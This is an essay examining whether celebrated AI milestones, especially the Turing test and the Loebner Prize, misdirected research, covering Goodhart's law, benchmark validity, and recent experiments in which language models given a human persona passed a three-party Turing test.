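# Celebrated milestones that misdirected AI research, and their lessons for alignment targets and safety thresholds

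## How a research milestone can mislead a field

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have often worked toward a famous target, such as a machine that could pass for a human in conversation, beat the world chess champion or translate without human help. Each of these is a flagship milestone, a single, widely known achievement that a field, its funders or the public treat as the sign of progress. Critics say that several such milestones drew effort, money or public attention to the wrong work for decades, though others dispute this in each case. Judging these claims requires knowing how a milestone can mislead a field and what evidence would show that it did.

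### Milestones, benchmarks and thresholds

*Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards* (Volz and Naujoks, 2020) defines a milestone challenge as one specific problem that a program must solve in a specific environment under stated constraints. A match against the world chess champion is an example. In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a score that many research groups use to compare their methods. ImageNet, for example, contains more than a million labelled photographs, and a program's score depends on how often it names the pictured object correctly.

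Systems usually either pass or fail a milestone, and often only one ever passes. Volz and Naujoks note that the systems behind famous game victories tend to combine many interacting components and need expensive computers, so other researchers cannot afford to test them extensively and seldom have a rival system for comparison. A benchmark, by contrast, gives every entrant a score, but it can still become a milestone when one score level becomes famous. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) cites a January 2021 announcement in which Microsoft called its model's better-than-human score on SuperGLUE, a set of English-language tasks, "an important milestone toward general AI".

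A threshold is a level of a measured quantity or ability at which someone has agreed to change a decision. For example, a university sets a minimum entry grade, and an AI developer promises extra safeguards for any model that can carry out some dangerous task. A team can reach a milestone without anyone having to act, but a threshold has failed if nobody acts on it. Both usually depend on a test, so faults in the test affect both.

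### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Nobody can measure intelligence directly. Early AI researchers could measure skill at chess, and many hoped that it went together with intelligence. They used chess skill as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they cared about. Psychologists call the quality of a proxy its construct validity, meaning how well a test measures what its users say it measures.

*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) distinguishes performance, which is how well a system does on a particular test, from capability, the underlying trait that explains the result. Burden asks how we should interpret the 1997 victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the world chess champion Garry Kasparov if the machine could also lose to an amateur. Deep Blue would still have won the match, but it would be doubtful that the win showed it was good at chess, and even more doubtful that it showed intelligence.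 Burden adds that a test can be valid for one population and useless for another. A written intelligence test may work well on people, but a dog would score zero, partly because dogs cannot read. A test can also lead people to overestimate a machine, because a person who plays championship chess can do many other things, while a chess program may not be able to do any of them.

Large benchmarks have the same weakness. Raji and colleagues point out that researchers treated ImageNet as a measure of general object recognition, although its photographs tend to centre the object, and 45% of the images in the 2011 version came from the United States, compared with about 1% each from China and India. A high score was good evidence of how well a model handled similar photographs, but weaker evidence of general object recognition.

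A proxy can become less reliable when it is used to hand out rewards. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the point its familiar form: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies this to AI benchmarks.

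In an invented example, a funder wants programs that understand contracts but cannot observe understanding, so it uses a quiz. Two projects receive $5 million each in the first year. Project A studies the style of the quiz and gains 30 points, while its program's real ability rises by 5. Project B works on harder problems that the quiz mostly leaves out. It gains 10 points, while its program's real ability rises by 20. After that, the funder divides $10 million a year in proportion to the previous year's gains in score, and each project's gains grow or shrink with its budget.

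| Year | Project A's budget ($m) | Project B's budget ($m) | Combined gain in score | Combined gain in real ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 40 | 25 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 50 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 56 | 13 |

Measured progress speeds up every year while real progress falls by almost half. If the funder could have seen real ability and divided the second year's money accordingly, Project B would have received $8 million and the combined gain in ability would have been 34. Nobody in this example cheats. Project A has found a shortcut, a way to reach a target without the ability that the target was meant to show. If Project B had also led on score, the funder would have sent the money to the right place by relying on the quiz, so a field's use of a proxy does not by itself prove harm.

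Present-day AI developers face a version of the funder's quiz. *Leaderboard Incentives* models benchmark competition as a mathematical game in which developers can spend resources on inflating their scores. Under current benchmarks the game has no Nash equilibrium, which means that whatever the developers choose, at least one of them could do better by changing its choice alone. Under mild conditions, a different testing protocol called "tune-before-test" produces a single equilibrium, in which the ranking reflects real quality. The incentive to inflate scores therefore comes from the design of the test and can be fixed by changing that design.

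*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) examined how much optimising for benchmarks inflates estimates of model capabilities. It estimated those capabilities twice, once from benchmarks that AI companies optimise for and once from benchmarks that they do not. The estimates from the first group were only 0.12 units higher on the study's capability scale. The comparison is indirect, because the method needs an anchor benchmark and no anchor can belong to both groups. It also may not reveal whether a whole field is working on the wrong kind of problem, since both groups of benchmarks may then miss the same thing and the gap between their estimates would still be small.

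### Three kinds of harm

The invented funder did one kind of harm by rewarding the wrong work. Raji and colleagues argue that benchmarks in general redirect research in this way. It is normal for sponsors to intend some redirection. The US standards institute NIST put more than $6.5 million into a face-recognition challenge between 1993 and 1998 because the Department of Defense wanted the technology. Redirection becomes a problem, in their view, when researchers treat a narrow test as a measure of general ability. The creators of GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, chose its tasks from 30 proposals gathered in an informal survey of colleagues, and filtered them largely on practical grounds such as licensing and file formats. Raji and colleagues also quote computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff's observation that many researchers had competed to classify irises and mushrooms in standard datasets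 without any apparent effect on botany or mycology.

They also argue that a benchmark favours certain methods. Chess led researchers in the 1960s towards deep search through possible moves, and benchmarks with very large training sets favoured models that use a lot of computing power. However, this is a position paper that collects examples and historians' judgements, and it does not measure how much work would otherwise have gone elsewhere. It also credits ImageNet with making the deep learning movement possible, which a defender of benchmarks could cite with equal effect.

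A missed target can do harm by ending useful work. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt promoted the perceptron, a simple artificial neural network, and *Science* suggested that it might eventually learn, make decisions and translate languages. According to Koch and Peterson's *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), interest in neural networks collapsed after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a proof in 1969 that perceptrons could not solve a class of simple problems. Interest revived in the mid-1980s, when researchers showed that networks with additional layers escaped this limitation. The proof was sound, but the field lost out by abandoning a whole family of methods over the failings of its simplest member.

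Success can also end work too early. When programs reach the top of a benchmark, researchers generally build a harder one, but a milestone has no obvious successor, and the sponsor already has the publicity. The duller work of finding out which parts of the winning system mattered and where else they would help then tends to go undone. Volz and Naujoks give a mild example. Monte-Carlo tree search, a method that picks moves by sampling possible continuations, did well in game-playing competitions for a decade without a comparable effect on the commercial games industry. They suspect that studios on tight budgets could not justify the cost of adopting a method whose benefits for their own games nobody had made clear.

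### When a milestone counts as misdirection

Harm of any of these kinds amounts to misdirection if the following conditions hold:

1. The milestone drew real effort or money, or caused their withdrawal.
2. What it rewarded carried over poorly to other problems, or what it closed down was valuable.
3. A better course was open at the time.

Budgets are the clearest evidence that a milestone changed research, and they can show that a famous one had little effect. J. C. R. Licklider, who directed early computing programmes at the US defence research agency ARPA, had the motto "Fund people, not projects!" In 1963 ARPA gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $2.2 million, much of which went to Minsky's group, and for decades similar grants went to a few elite laboratories with few conditions. Under this arrangement, a target could get wide press coverage and still have very little influence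 on who received funding.

Koch and Peterson come closest to measuring the effect of benchmarks on a field, using publication counts to track where effort went. They searched 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI venues, dated 1993 to 2018, for keywords belonging to five approaches to AI. From 2013, the year after a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet competition by a wide margin, the rate of deep learning papers rose sharply while the rates for other approaches stayed flat, so their share of a fast-growing field shrank. Koch and Peterson blame this partly on benchmarking, because when contributions are judged by record scores, the safest career move is to improve the current best system slightly. But they also attribute the shift to graphics processors, huge datasets and the money of large technology firms, and the counts can't separate these causes. Nor do the counts show that many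 researchers switched approaches, since the other rates would also have stayed flat if newcomers had chosen deep learning and hardly anyone had left the older methods. A later paper on this history, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes benchmarking and deep learning as strengthening each other, which makes their separate effects even harder to determine.

*The Trust Paradox* (2026), an interview study of computer scientists, notes that there is still little empirical evidence on how researchers in different subfields use leaderboards day to day. Counting papers may also become less informative, because companies now establish the state of the art mainly through press releases and blog posts, as Baack, Buschek and Bohacek observe in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (2026).

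Interviews with participants can reveal motives, which counts cannot. Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people, among them the linguist Mark Liberman, who remembered a colleague's complaint that formal evaluation was "like being in first grade again". Such recollections need care because many leading figures of AI's first three decades had died, so the interviewers spoke to academics who had trained in their groups. People also have some reason to blame a contest that their approach lost.

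Carry-over is the usefulness of methods developed for one target on other problems. The best evidence of it is a technique's later use, which can take a long time to appear. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) trace one example in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*. Researchers working between machine learning and computational linguistics developed the attention mechanism, which lets a network weigh the relevance of different parts of its input. Attention became the core of the transformer architecture, which AlphaFold2 then adapted to predict protein structure. Anyone who assessed the translation research behind attention before these developments would have undervalued it.

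The hardest condition to establish is that a better course was open, because it concerns events that did not happen. A method that won later counts only if researchers knew of it at the time, could have made it work with the machines and data they had, and would probably have taken it up without the milestone.

The shift away from neural networks around 2000 shows how hard it can be to judge whether a field was misled. Support vector machines, a statistical method for sorting data into classes, looked stronger on the benchmarks of the day, so researchers turned to them. Lotfi and colleagues call the shift "locally rational but ultimately misleading", since neural networks later became the foundation of the field. But Koch and Peterson's history gives reason to doubt that anyone chose badly. AlexNet had almost the same design as LeNet, a network from 1989, but was far larger, with 60 million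 adjustable parameters instead of about 10,000. That scale required both graphics processors and a dataset of ImageNet's size, and Andrew Ng and his students did not show how much graphics processors could speed up training until 2007. A funder who backed neural networks in 2000 might have waited a decade for a return, or the extra money might have made the hardware and datasets available sooner.

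Having no shared target is not obviously better. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) examines 152 papers on AI models for satellite and aerial imagery. The papers used 401 benchmarks, and the three most popular accounted for only 10.6% of all evaluations, so nobody can say which models work best. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) notes that a single dominant benchmark favours methods that already suit its quirks, but a choice of several lets researchers report the ones on which they happen to do well. Moritz Hardt, in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, accepts most of the criticisms of benchmarks but still calls them "the mistake that made machine learning".

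Statistics can partly substitute for the missing history by comparing a field that an event affected with one that it did not, before and after the event. The comparison is fair only if the two fields were on parallel trends beforehand. *A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact* (2025) applies this method to the arrival of deep learning, using publication counts, and most of the research fields fail the parallel-trends check for 2002 to 2011. Deep learning had a fairly clear starting date and produced thousands of papers. Older milestones give researchers much less to work with, and the ones people remember are mostly the notorious ones. For those cases, evidence for the third condition has to come from documents showing that someone at the time proposed an alternative, feasible with the machines and money then available, that lost out to the famous target.

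## The Turing test as a goal for AI

The Turing test is the most famous target in AI, and it is older than the field's name. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing described a game in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation, and other writers soon turned the game into a test of machine intelligence. Critics say it has steered AI towards trickery and away from useful machines. Language models have now passed the test, so people can debate its worth as a goal without having to guess what a pass would show.

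### The imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion and replaced it with a game. An interrogator in a separate room exchanges written messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is the woman. The man tries to cause a mistake, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

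The paper is inconsistent about the details. In a later passage a man replaces the woman as the machine's opponent, and the sample questions, which include requests for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move, would do little to distinguish men from women. *Turing Test*, a review of fifty years of debate (Saygin, Cicekli and Akman, 2000), defends the original arrangement as a fair comparison, because the man and the machine both pretend to be something they are not and the man's success rate sets a standard for the machine. Most later writers dropped the gender question. In the usual version today, an interrogator talks to a human and a machine, both of which claim to be human, and decides which is the human.

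Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with about 10⁹ bits (125 megabytes) of storage would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Interrogators would then mistake the machine for the human at least 30% of the time, compared with 50% if they were guessing.

Turing foresaw that a machine might think in a way quite unlike a person and lose the game for that reason. He called this objection "a very strong one", and answered only that it need not worry anyone if a machine did manage to play well. One of his sample answers shows that playing well would include imitating human slowness and mistakes. When asked for a sum, the player pauses for about 30 seconds and then gives an answer that is wrong by 100.

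### The case that the goal did harm

Hayes and Ford (1995), in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, read Turing as proposing a definite research goal and argued that this goal had become a burden on AI. They misstate his forecast as a target of 70% success for the machine in ten-minute conversations. The error matters a little, because he forecast that the machine would fool interrogators 30% of the time, which is a much easier task.

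Several of their objections concern the game as an experiment. A pass could mean that the machine is intelligent or that the judge's questions were not telling enough. Deciding which questions are telling enough brings back the argument about intelligence that Turing wanted to avoid. Judges' standards also change over time. People once regarded fast mental arithmetic as a sign of intellectual talent but stopped when machines could do it, so a program built to satisfy one generation of judges may not satisfy the next.

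The game also doesn't measure how close an attempt came to succeeding. Hayes and Ford imagine a man who fails to seem feminine in a tenth of what he says. He would lose almost every game, and so would a man who got everything wrong. A research group that was most of the way to passing would therefore score nearly the same as one that had just begun.

They object to deception on practical rather than moral grounds. To win, a machine must hide any ability that people lack, monitor the impression it makes and persuade the judge that its human opponent is the machine. Researchers who took the test seriously would be building "an artificial con artist" and spending their time on details such as realistic typing errors.

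The most serious charge is that the goal led AI researchers to dismiss their successes. Hayes and Ford consider expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow field, hugely successful as a technology. Yet both academics and buyers thought the systems had somehow failed, and called them "brittle" because they worked only in their intended domain, a complaint few people would make about any other machine. Hayes and Ford blame the lingering influence of the test. They add that AI techniques had gone into cameras, copiers and cars without anyone calling the result AI.

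Their evidence for this influence is thin. They cite a textbook that defined AI as the attempt to build a machine that can reliably pass the Turing test, and a 1994 article in *The Atlantic* that called traditional AI a backwater partly because no program could converse convincingly. These sources show that some people judged the field by how well its programs could converse, but not that the test caused the disappointment with expert systems. Customers who had never heard of Turing could still dislike a program that failed just outside its specialty.

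*Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* (Whitby, 1997) makes a similar case and, like Hayes and Ford, compares AI with flight. Would-be aviators copied birds for centuries, but the Wright brothers succeeded by working out the principles of lift, stability and control. Their aircraft did not fly like a bird, and no aircraft today could pass for one, which nobody considers a failing. Whitby concludes that AI needs an account of intelligence that does not refer to humans at all, and that researchers who imitate people are building "intellectual statues" when users need tools.

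The comparison is weaker now in one respect, because imitating human output has proved a very productive way to build useful machines. Large language models learn from enormous quantities of human writing, starting by predicting which words people would use next. But their developers used imitation as a training method, and no one would have derived that method from the goal of fooling judges.

### Trying to detect nothing

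Hayes and Ford point out that the Turing test counts finding no difference as success, a design psychology students learn early to avoid. On the usual reading, a machine passes if interrogators cannot tell it from a human, so that they pick it as the human about half the time. But small or careless experiments also tend to find no difference.

Suppose that interrogators pick a machine as the human in 9 of 25 trials, or 36%. If they were guessing, they would get a result at least that low about 11% of the time. Researchers conventionally rule out chance only when it would produce such a result less than 5% of the time, so they could not conclude that this machine fails. If interrogators instead picked it in 144 of 400 trials, also 36%, it would clearly fail, because guessing would produce so low a result less than once in ten million experiments. Small experiments therefore make it easier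 for such a machine to pass. If its true rate is 36%, an experiment with 25 trials will miss the difference from guessing nearly three times in four.

Experimenters can partly answer this objection by deciding in advance how close to 50% the interrogators' error rate must be. If interrogators mistake the machine for the human in 200 of 400 trials, the true rate probably lies between 45% and 55%, which is positive evidence that they do little better than guess. Experimenters can also set a fixed level, such as the 30% implied by Turing's forecast, and test whether the machine exceeds it. More trials do not answer the rest of the objection, however, because a cleverer interrogator might have noticed something that all the others missed. The same problem arises whenever a favorable conclusion rests on a search that found nothing, as when a developer argues that a model is safe because testers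 could not get it to do something dangerous.

### How much research aimed at the test

These faults could have misled AI only if people worked towards the test, and the test's defenders say that hardly anyone did. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) treats the 1950 paper as a thought experiment about the power of digital computers and calls Hayes and Ford's reading anachronistic. On this account, the shifting versions of the game are illustrations and matter less than the argument. Turing had been content with chess as a first trial of machine intelligence until opponents objected in 1949 that it was too rule-bound to be impressive, so even the emphasis on language came from them. Gonçalves writes that John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two founders of AI, never considered running practical Turing tests. Following Turing, they defined their problem as making a machine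 behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human.

Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, gave much the same account in Business Insider's *'Nobody' in artificial intelligence is trying to pass the Turing Test*. He said Turing wanted to convince sceptics that intelligent machines did not depend on consciousness, and that the test "wasn't designed to create a research agenda". He added that almost nobody in AI was working on passing it, except perhaps as a hobby. The philosopher Daniel Dennett chaired the committee of a chatbot contest for three years. In his foreword to *Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, 2008), he recalled the problems that arise "when a thought experiment becomes a real experiment".

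Turing's own words fit this reading only in part. He wrote that the question concerned "imaginable computers" and not the ones then available, but also that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment. In his last section, he asks what steps researchers should take now "if the experiment is to be successful". He estimated that sixty programmers could perhaps write the program by hand in fifty years, then suggested that it would be quicker to build a simple program resembling a child's mind and teach it. Gonçalves takes "doing the experiment" to mean building such a learning machine. If so, Turing had a good research agenda, and a laboratory that followed it in 1950 would have started work on machine learning.

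Even critics who say the test misdirected AI offer little evidence that laboratories aimed to pass it. Hayes and Ford mention long-standing research programmes that it still guided, but name none. They also concede that anyone who announced it as an immediate goal would probably not be taken seriously. Whitby believes that it distracted researchers from more promising work between 1966 and 1973, and after that mainly distracted philosophers. He admits that these dates, taken from the publication of the early chatbots ELIZA and PARRY, are somewhat arbitrary. He also accepts that few researchers would openly defend work on the imitation game as useful AI, and places the test's influence at "a subconscious or subcultural level", where it is very hard to check. French, another critic, says in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* (2012) that the field took the test very seriously in its early years,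 but that serious researchers turned elsewhere once they saw how hard it was.

Grants that name the test are few and marginal. According to *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Sloan Foundation paid the running costs of the first Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots. An award abstract on the grants database Grantome describes an NSF-supported exhibit in which an animated Turing encourages visitors to study computer science and help future computers pass the test, which is more recruitment than research. A larger grant went to work that only resembles the test. Campus Technology's *UIC, Central Florida Win Grant To Make Historic Avatars* (2007) reports that the NSF gave two universities $500,000 over three years for lifelike figures that could converse with students or interview clients. The project aimed to preserve a record of real people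 and serve the public, and did not require anyone to mistake the figures for humans.

Because ARPA attached so few conditions to its large grants, a group that privately hoped to pass the Turing test would not have needed to say so in a proposal. The lack of grants for passing the test is therefore weaker evidence that researchers weren't pursuing it than it would be in a field that funded projects one by one.

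### Language models pass

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists then at the University of California San Diego, ran the three-party test on modern language models. They reported two experiments in a preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), and added a third in a journal article, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026).

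In the first two experiments, 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online workers played in pairs, taking turns as interrogator and human witness. The interrogator used a split screen to exchange messages with the human and an AI system at the same time, for up to five minutes. The AI systems replied after a short delay based on message length. The interrogator then chose which witness was human, said how confident they were and gave a reason. Half the conversations had eight messages or fewer.

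Jones and Bergen mainly tested two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, each with two prompts. The first prompt told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and supplied background such as recent news and the rules of the game. The second added a persona, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had picked this persona and these two models after trying 5 prompts and 7 models in an exploratory study. For comparison, they included GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, without the persona, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules.

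The table gives the share of games in which interrogators picked each system as the human.

| System | Undergraduates | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

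Jones and Bergen knew that a failure to find a difference might only mean that interrogators were guessing, so they used ELIZA as a check. Interrogators did much better than chance at telling ELIZA from a person, so they were not all guessing. This check is fairly undemanding, because an interrogator who can spot a sixty-year-old script may still miss subtler signs. GPT-4.5's result does not need the check, because the experiment did find a difference. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more often than they picked the real person.

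Treating "no significant difference" from half as a pass is a problem for the weaker results. Online workers picked GPT-4.5 without its persona as the human in 32 of 76 games, which is not significantly below half, so the model passed with this group under that rule. Across online workers and undergraduates together, the count was 50 of 141, which is far too low to be explained by random guessing. LLaMa-3.1 with the persona has a stronger claim to passing, but its record of 49 wins in 108 games against undergraduates is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 55%.

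The third experiment raised the time limit from five minutes to 15, in case five had been too short. It used 205 online workers, bringing the total across the experiments to nearly 500 people. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the experiment used its successor, GPT-5, with the same persona. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa-3.1 in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. The conversations were nearly three times as long as before, but interrogators still did not reliably identify either language model as the machine. Nobody knows how GPT-4.5 would have done over 15 minutes.

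### What the pass showed

The results confirm much of what Hayes and Ford said about the test as a measuring instrument. GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, scored almost the same as ELIZA, a short script. A test with useful partial credit would have reflected the decades of progress in computing between them. Results also depended on the judges. LLaMa-3.1 with its persona beat its human opponents in most games judged by online workers but lost most of those judged by undergraduates. Undergraduates asked more questions about logic and mathematics, but they were also better at nearly every other line of questioning, perhaps because they shared a campus with the human witnesses.

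Interrogators rarely asked the kind of question Turing had imagined. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their choices, they most often mentioned the witness's style of language. Some judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic for an AI, and witnesses who did not know something often turned out to be human. Computers have been good at arithmetic for so long that people no longer take it as a sign of humanity. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concluded that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness" rather than the problem-solving intelligence Turing probably had in mind.

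GPT-4.5's 73% success rate is odd because it means the people who played against it passed for human only 27% of the time. Jones and Bergen explain that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how humans and machines behave, and a machine can fit their idea of a human better than a real person does.

Jones and Bergen think simple tricks can't account for the pass, because in a three-party test the machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it meets. ELIZA's low score supports them, since that program relies entirely on tricks and scored well below half. But the persona raised GPT-4.5's score by 37 percentage points without giving the model any new ability to reason. A large part of the score therefore depended on presentation, and a further part on real skill in conversation. The test doesn't measure how much of that skill counts as intelligence. *Why It's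 Time to Sunset the Turing Test*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a Royal Society meeting in October 2025 where Cambridge professor Sarah Dillon took the similar view that a pass proves only that a machine can imitate some of a human's intellectual operations.

GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 are general-purpose models that were not built to win the imitation game, and their only preparation for it was a page of instructions. This matters because Gonçalves argues that Turing meant to exclude machines engineered to pass. In a 1951 lecture, Turing said that arranging a machine's education to produce an intended result would be "a gross form of cheating". A strict reader might object to the persona on those grounds. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some instructions, and that a language model with none would simply admit to being an AI. Their reply is reasonable, but the models'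 failure without the persona still shows that GPT-4.5 could not reliably work out for itself what sort of human to be, though it could act like a convincing one once told.

The pass also contradicted some confident forecasts. Whitby doubted that enough memory and performance alone would let a computer pass, and thought that probably none ever would. French was convinced in 2012 that no machine would pass in the foreseeable future, because an interrogator could always ask about the experience of having a body. But asking about human experiences was one of the least effective strategies that Jones and Bergen's interrogators used, possibly because people have written so much about such experiences.

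Gonçalves credits the Turing test pass with two scientific discoveries: that machine learning systems improve in characteristic ways once they have enough data and computing power, and that a machine can master language from patterns of use, without hand-written rules. Both are very important, but researchers could have learned them from language models that never played the imitation game, so the discoveries provide little support for using the test as a goal.

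### Whether the goal misdirected AI

The weakest part of the misdirection charge is the claim that the test drew real effort or money. The known grants are small, the founders of the field did not try to run the test, and the test's critics agree that serious researchers had left it alone long before 1995. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, made a newer version of the charge at the Royal Society meeting, saying that society is placing "truly massive bets" on human-level AI being close, in no small part because language models arguably pass the test. But investors have other reasons to fund products that so many people use, and his remark doesn't show how much of the investment is due to the test.

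The criticism is stronger on whether work toward passing the test is useful for anything else. Practice at fooling judges teaches developers about human credulity, and the persona that got GPT-4.5 judged human 73% of the time would make it a worse assistant for most purposes. Hayes and Ford were also right that researchers would do better to work on vision, expert systems or any other part of the problem without pretending to build a person. But most researchers were already doing so, which is evidence against the claim that the test misdirected them.

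Gonçalves's defence does not refute the remaining claim, that AI researchers disowned the field's useful systems. Researchers can take their definition of success from Turing without ever staging his game, and may then undervalue machines that do not resemble people. This would count as misdirection if those machines lost support as a result. The evidence would be a report or letter in which a sponsor refused to fund an expert system because it fell short of human intelligence, but neither Hayes and Ford nor Whitby cites one.

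## The Loebner Prize, 1991 to 2019

Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer with a doctorate in sociology, paid people to attempt the Turing test, which AI researchers had mostly declined to do. He promised $100,000 for the first program to pass it in full and a small award every year for the most human-like entry. His contest ran from 1991 to 2019, and the entries are a record of what people built when their goal was a program that could pass for human.

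### The first contest

The first contest took place on 8 November 1991 at the Computer Museum in Boston. Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist who served as a referee, described it in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*. Daniel Dennett's prize committee had spent almost two years planning the event and knew that no program could pass as human in an unrestricted conversation. The committee therefore gave each program and each human a single topic, and told the judges to keep to it. Judges also had to talk as they would to any other person, without "trickery or guile". The committee chose judges with no special knowledge of computers from members of the public who had answered a newspaper advertisement.

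Ten judges were supposed to spend about 15 minutes each with six programs and four humans. Three rented computers failed to connect, and after almost two hours of attempted repairs the committee went ahead with only two humans. It also cut the conversations to about seven minutes so that reporters could meet their deadlines. The programs' topics included Burgundy wines, dry martinis and dissatisfaction in relationships, and the humans chose Shakespeare and women's clothing.

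Each judge ranked the eight from least to most human, and the program with the best average rank won $1,500. Each judge also drew a line across the ranking to separate those they thought were machines from those they thought were people. The line did not affect the award, but it recorded which programs each judge had mistaken for a person.

On average, the judges ranked both humans above every program, but five of the ten judged the winning program, Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist, to be human. Two judges made the same mistake about the program that discussed relationships, and one about a program that posed as a seven-year-old. In total, the judges made eight errors in 60 judgements of programs, or 13%. Three judges mistook Cynthia Clay, the Shakespeare enthusiast, for a machine, at least one of them because they thought no human would know so much about Shakespeare. *Computers Fool Humans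 In Restricted Turing Test* (1992), in the newsletter of the host, The Computer Museum, reports that only two judges mistook her for a machine.

The equipment failure may have caused some of the errors. The committee had told judges that at least two of the eight were human, and after the failure exactly two were. A judge who followed this instruction and classified Clay as a machine therefore had to classify a program as human. Robert Epstein, the psychologist who directed the contest, replied that the instruction could have forced only two of the mistakes. Two mistakes would still be a quarter of the total.

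### How the winning program worked

PC Therapist descended from ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had written in 1965. ELIZA plays a psychotherapist who helps clients by restating what they say. It does this without understanding the words. It looks for a keyword in the user's sentence, then gives a stock reply or returns the sentence with the pronouns swapped. In a sample conversation that Zimmer (1992) printed in *Discover* magazine, a user types "You don't argue with me" and ELIZA answers, "Why do you think I don't argue with you?"

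*Turing Test, Etc* (Seibel, 1992) reports that the contest's organisers had prospective judges chat with ELIZA on a laptop with no wires connecting it to anything. More than half said they had been talking to a human. The organisers therefore had good reason to expect, before the contest began, that a very simple program would fool some of the judges.

Weintraub began his own program in 1986 after finding ELIZA repetitive. He added thousands of amusing quotations and, by Zimmer's account, some analysis of grammar, but the transcripts show that the program still used ELIZA's methods. One judge remarked that the weather was unpleasant, wrote "Now I think I'm ready for some fun" and asked for a joke. The program replied with a stock line about how everybody talks about the weather. It then asked why the judge needed to tell it "now you think you're ready for some fun", repeating the judge's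 sentence with "I" changed to "you". This substitution fails on slightly harder sentences. When the judge complained, "You're trying to make this difficult for me aren't you?", the program asked why the judge thought it was "trying to make this difficult for you aren't i".

Weintraub cleverly entered under the topic "whimsical conversation", which is a style rather than a subject. Judges could take a nonsensical reply as whimsy, and a reply that happened to fit seemed witty. Shieber called this an elegant use of a loophole and thought Weintraub deserved to win.

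The ban on trickery also helped the programs. At the press conference afterwards, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program later repeated it, and asking the same question several times, but the rules prohibited both. Dennett himself had warned in 1985 that restricting judges' questions leads people to badly overestimate computers.

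Limiting the topic also did less than the committee hoped. Shieber distinguished a subject, such as finance, from a task, such as withdrawing money from an account. A programmer can work on withdrawals alone and check whether the program gets them right, but people chatting about finance can still say almost anything. The referees had trouble deciding what counted as on topic. When someone asked Clay why people called Mario Cuomo, then governor of New York, "Hamlet on the Hudson", the referees worried about whether this was a question about Shakespeare.

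### Personas that excuse failure

Shieber named Weintraub's strategy "parry's finesse" after PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid patient. Kenneth Colby, who wrote PARRY, had also entered the relationships program in 1991. In an experiment published in 1972, psychiatrists read transcripts of conversations with PARRY and with real paranoid patients, and did no better than chance at picking out the program. Psychiatrists expect evasive or irrelevant answers from such patients, so PARRY's failures looked like symptoms. Weizenbaum responded with a mock announcement of a program that simulated an autistic patient by not responding at all, which he said could run on a typewriter with no computer attached.

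Colby had a better reason than Weintraub for choosing such a character, because he wanted to model paranoia and needed to know whether his model resembled it. His result was some evidence that it did, at least on paper, but very poor evidence that PARRY could hold a conversation.

In 2014 the University of Reading announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test at an event in London. The program posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, Ukraine. His age excused his ignorance, and being a non-native English speaker excused his odd sentences. After five-minute conversations, ten of 30 judges (33%) took him for human, just above the 30% implied by Turing's forecast. With so few judges, a program that fooled people 25% of the time on average would fool ten or more of them about once in five attempts.

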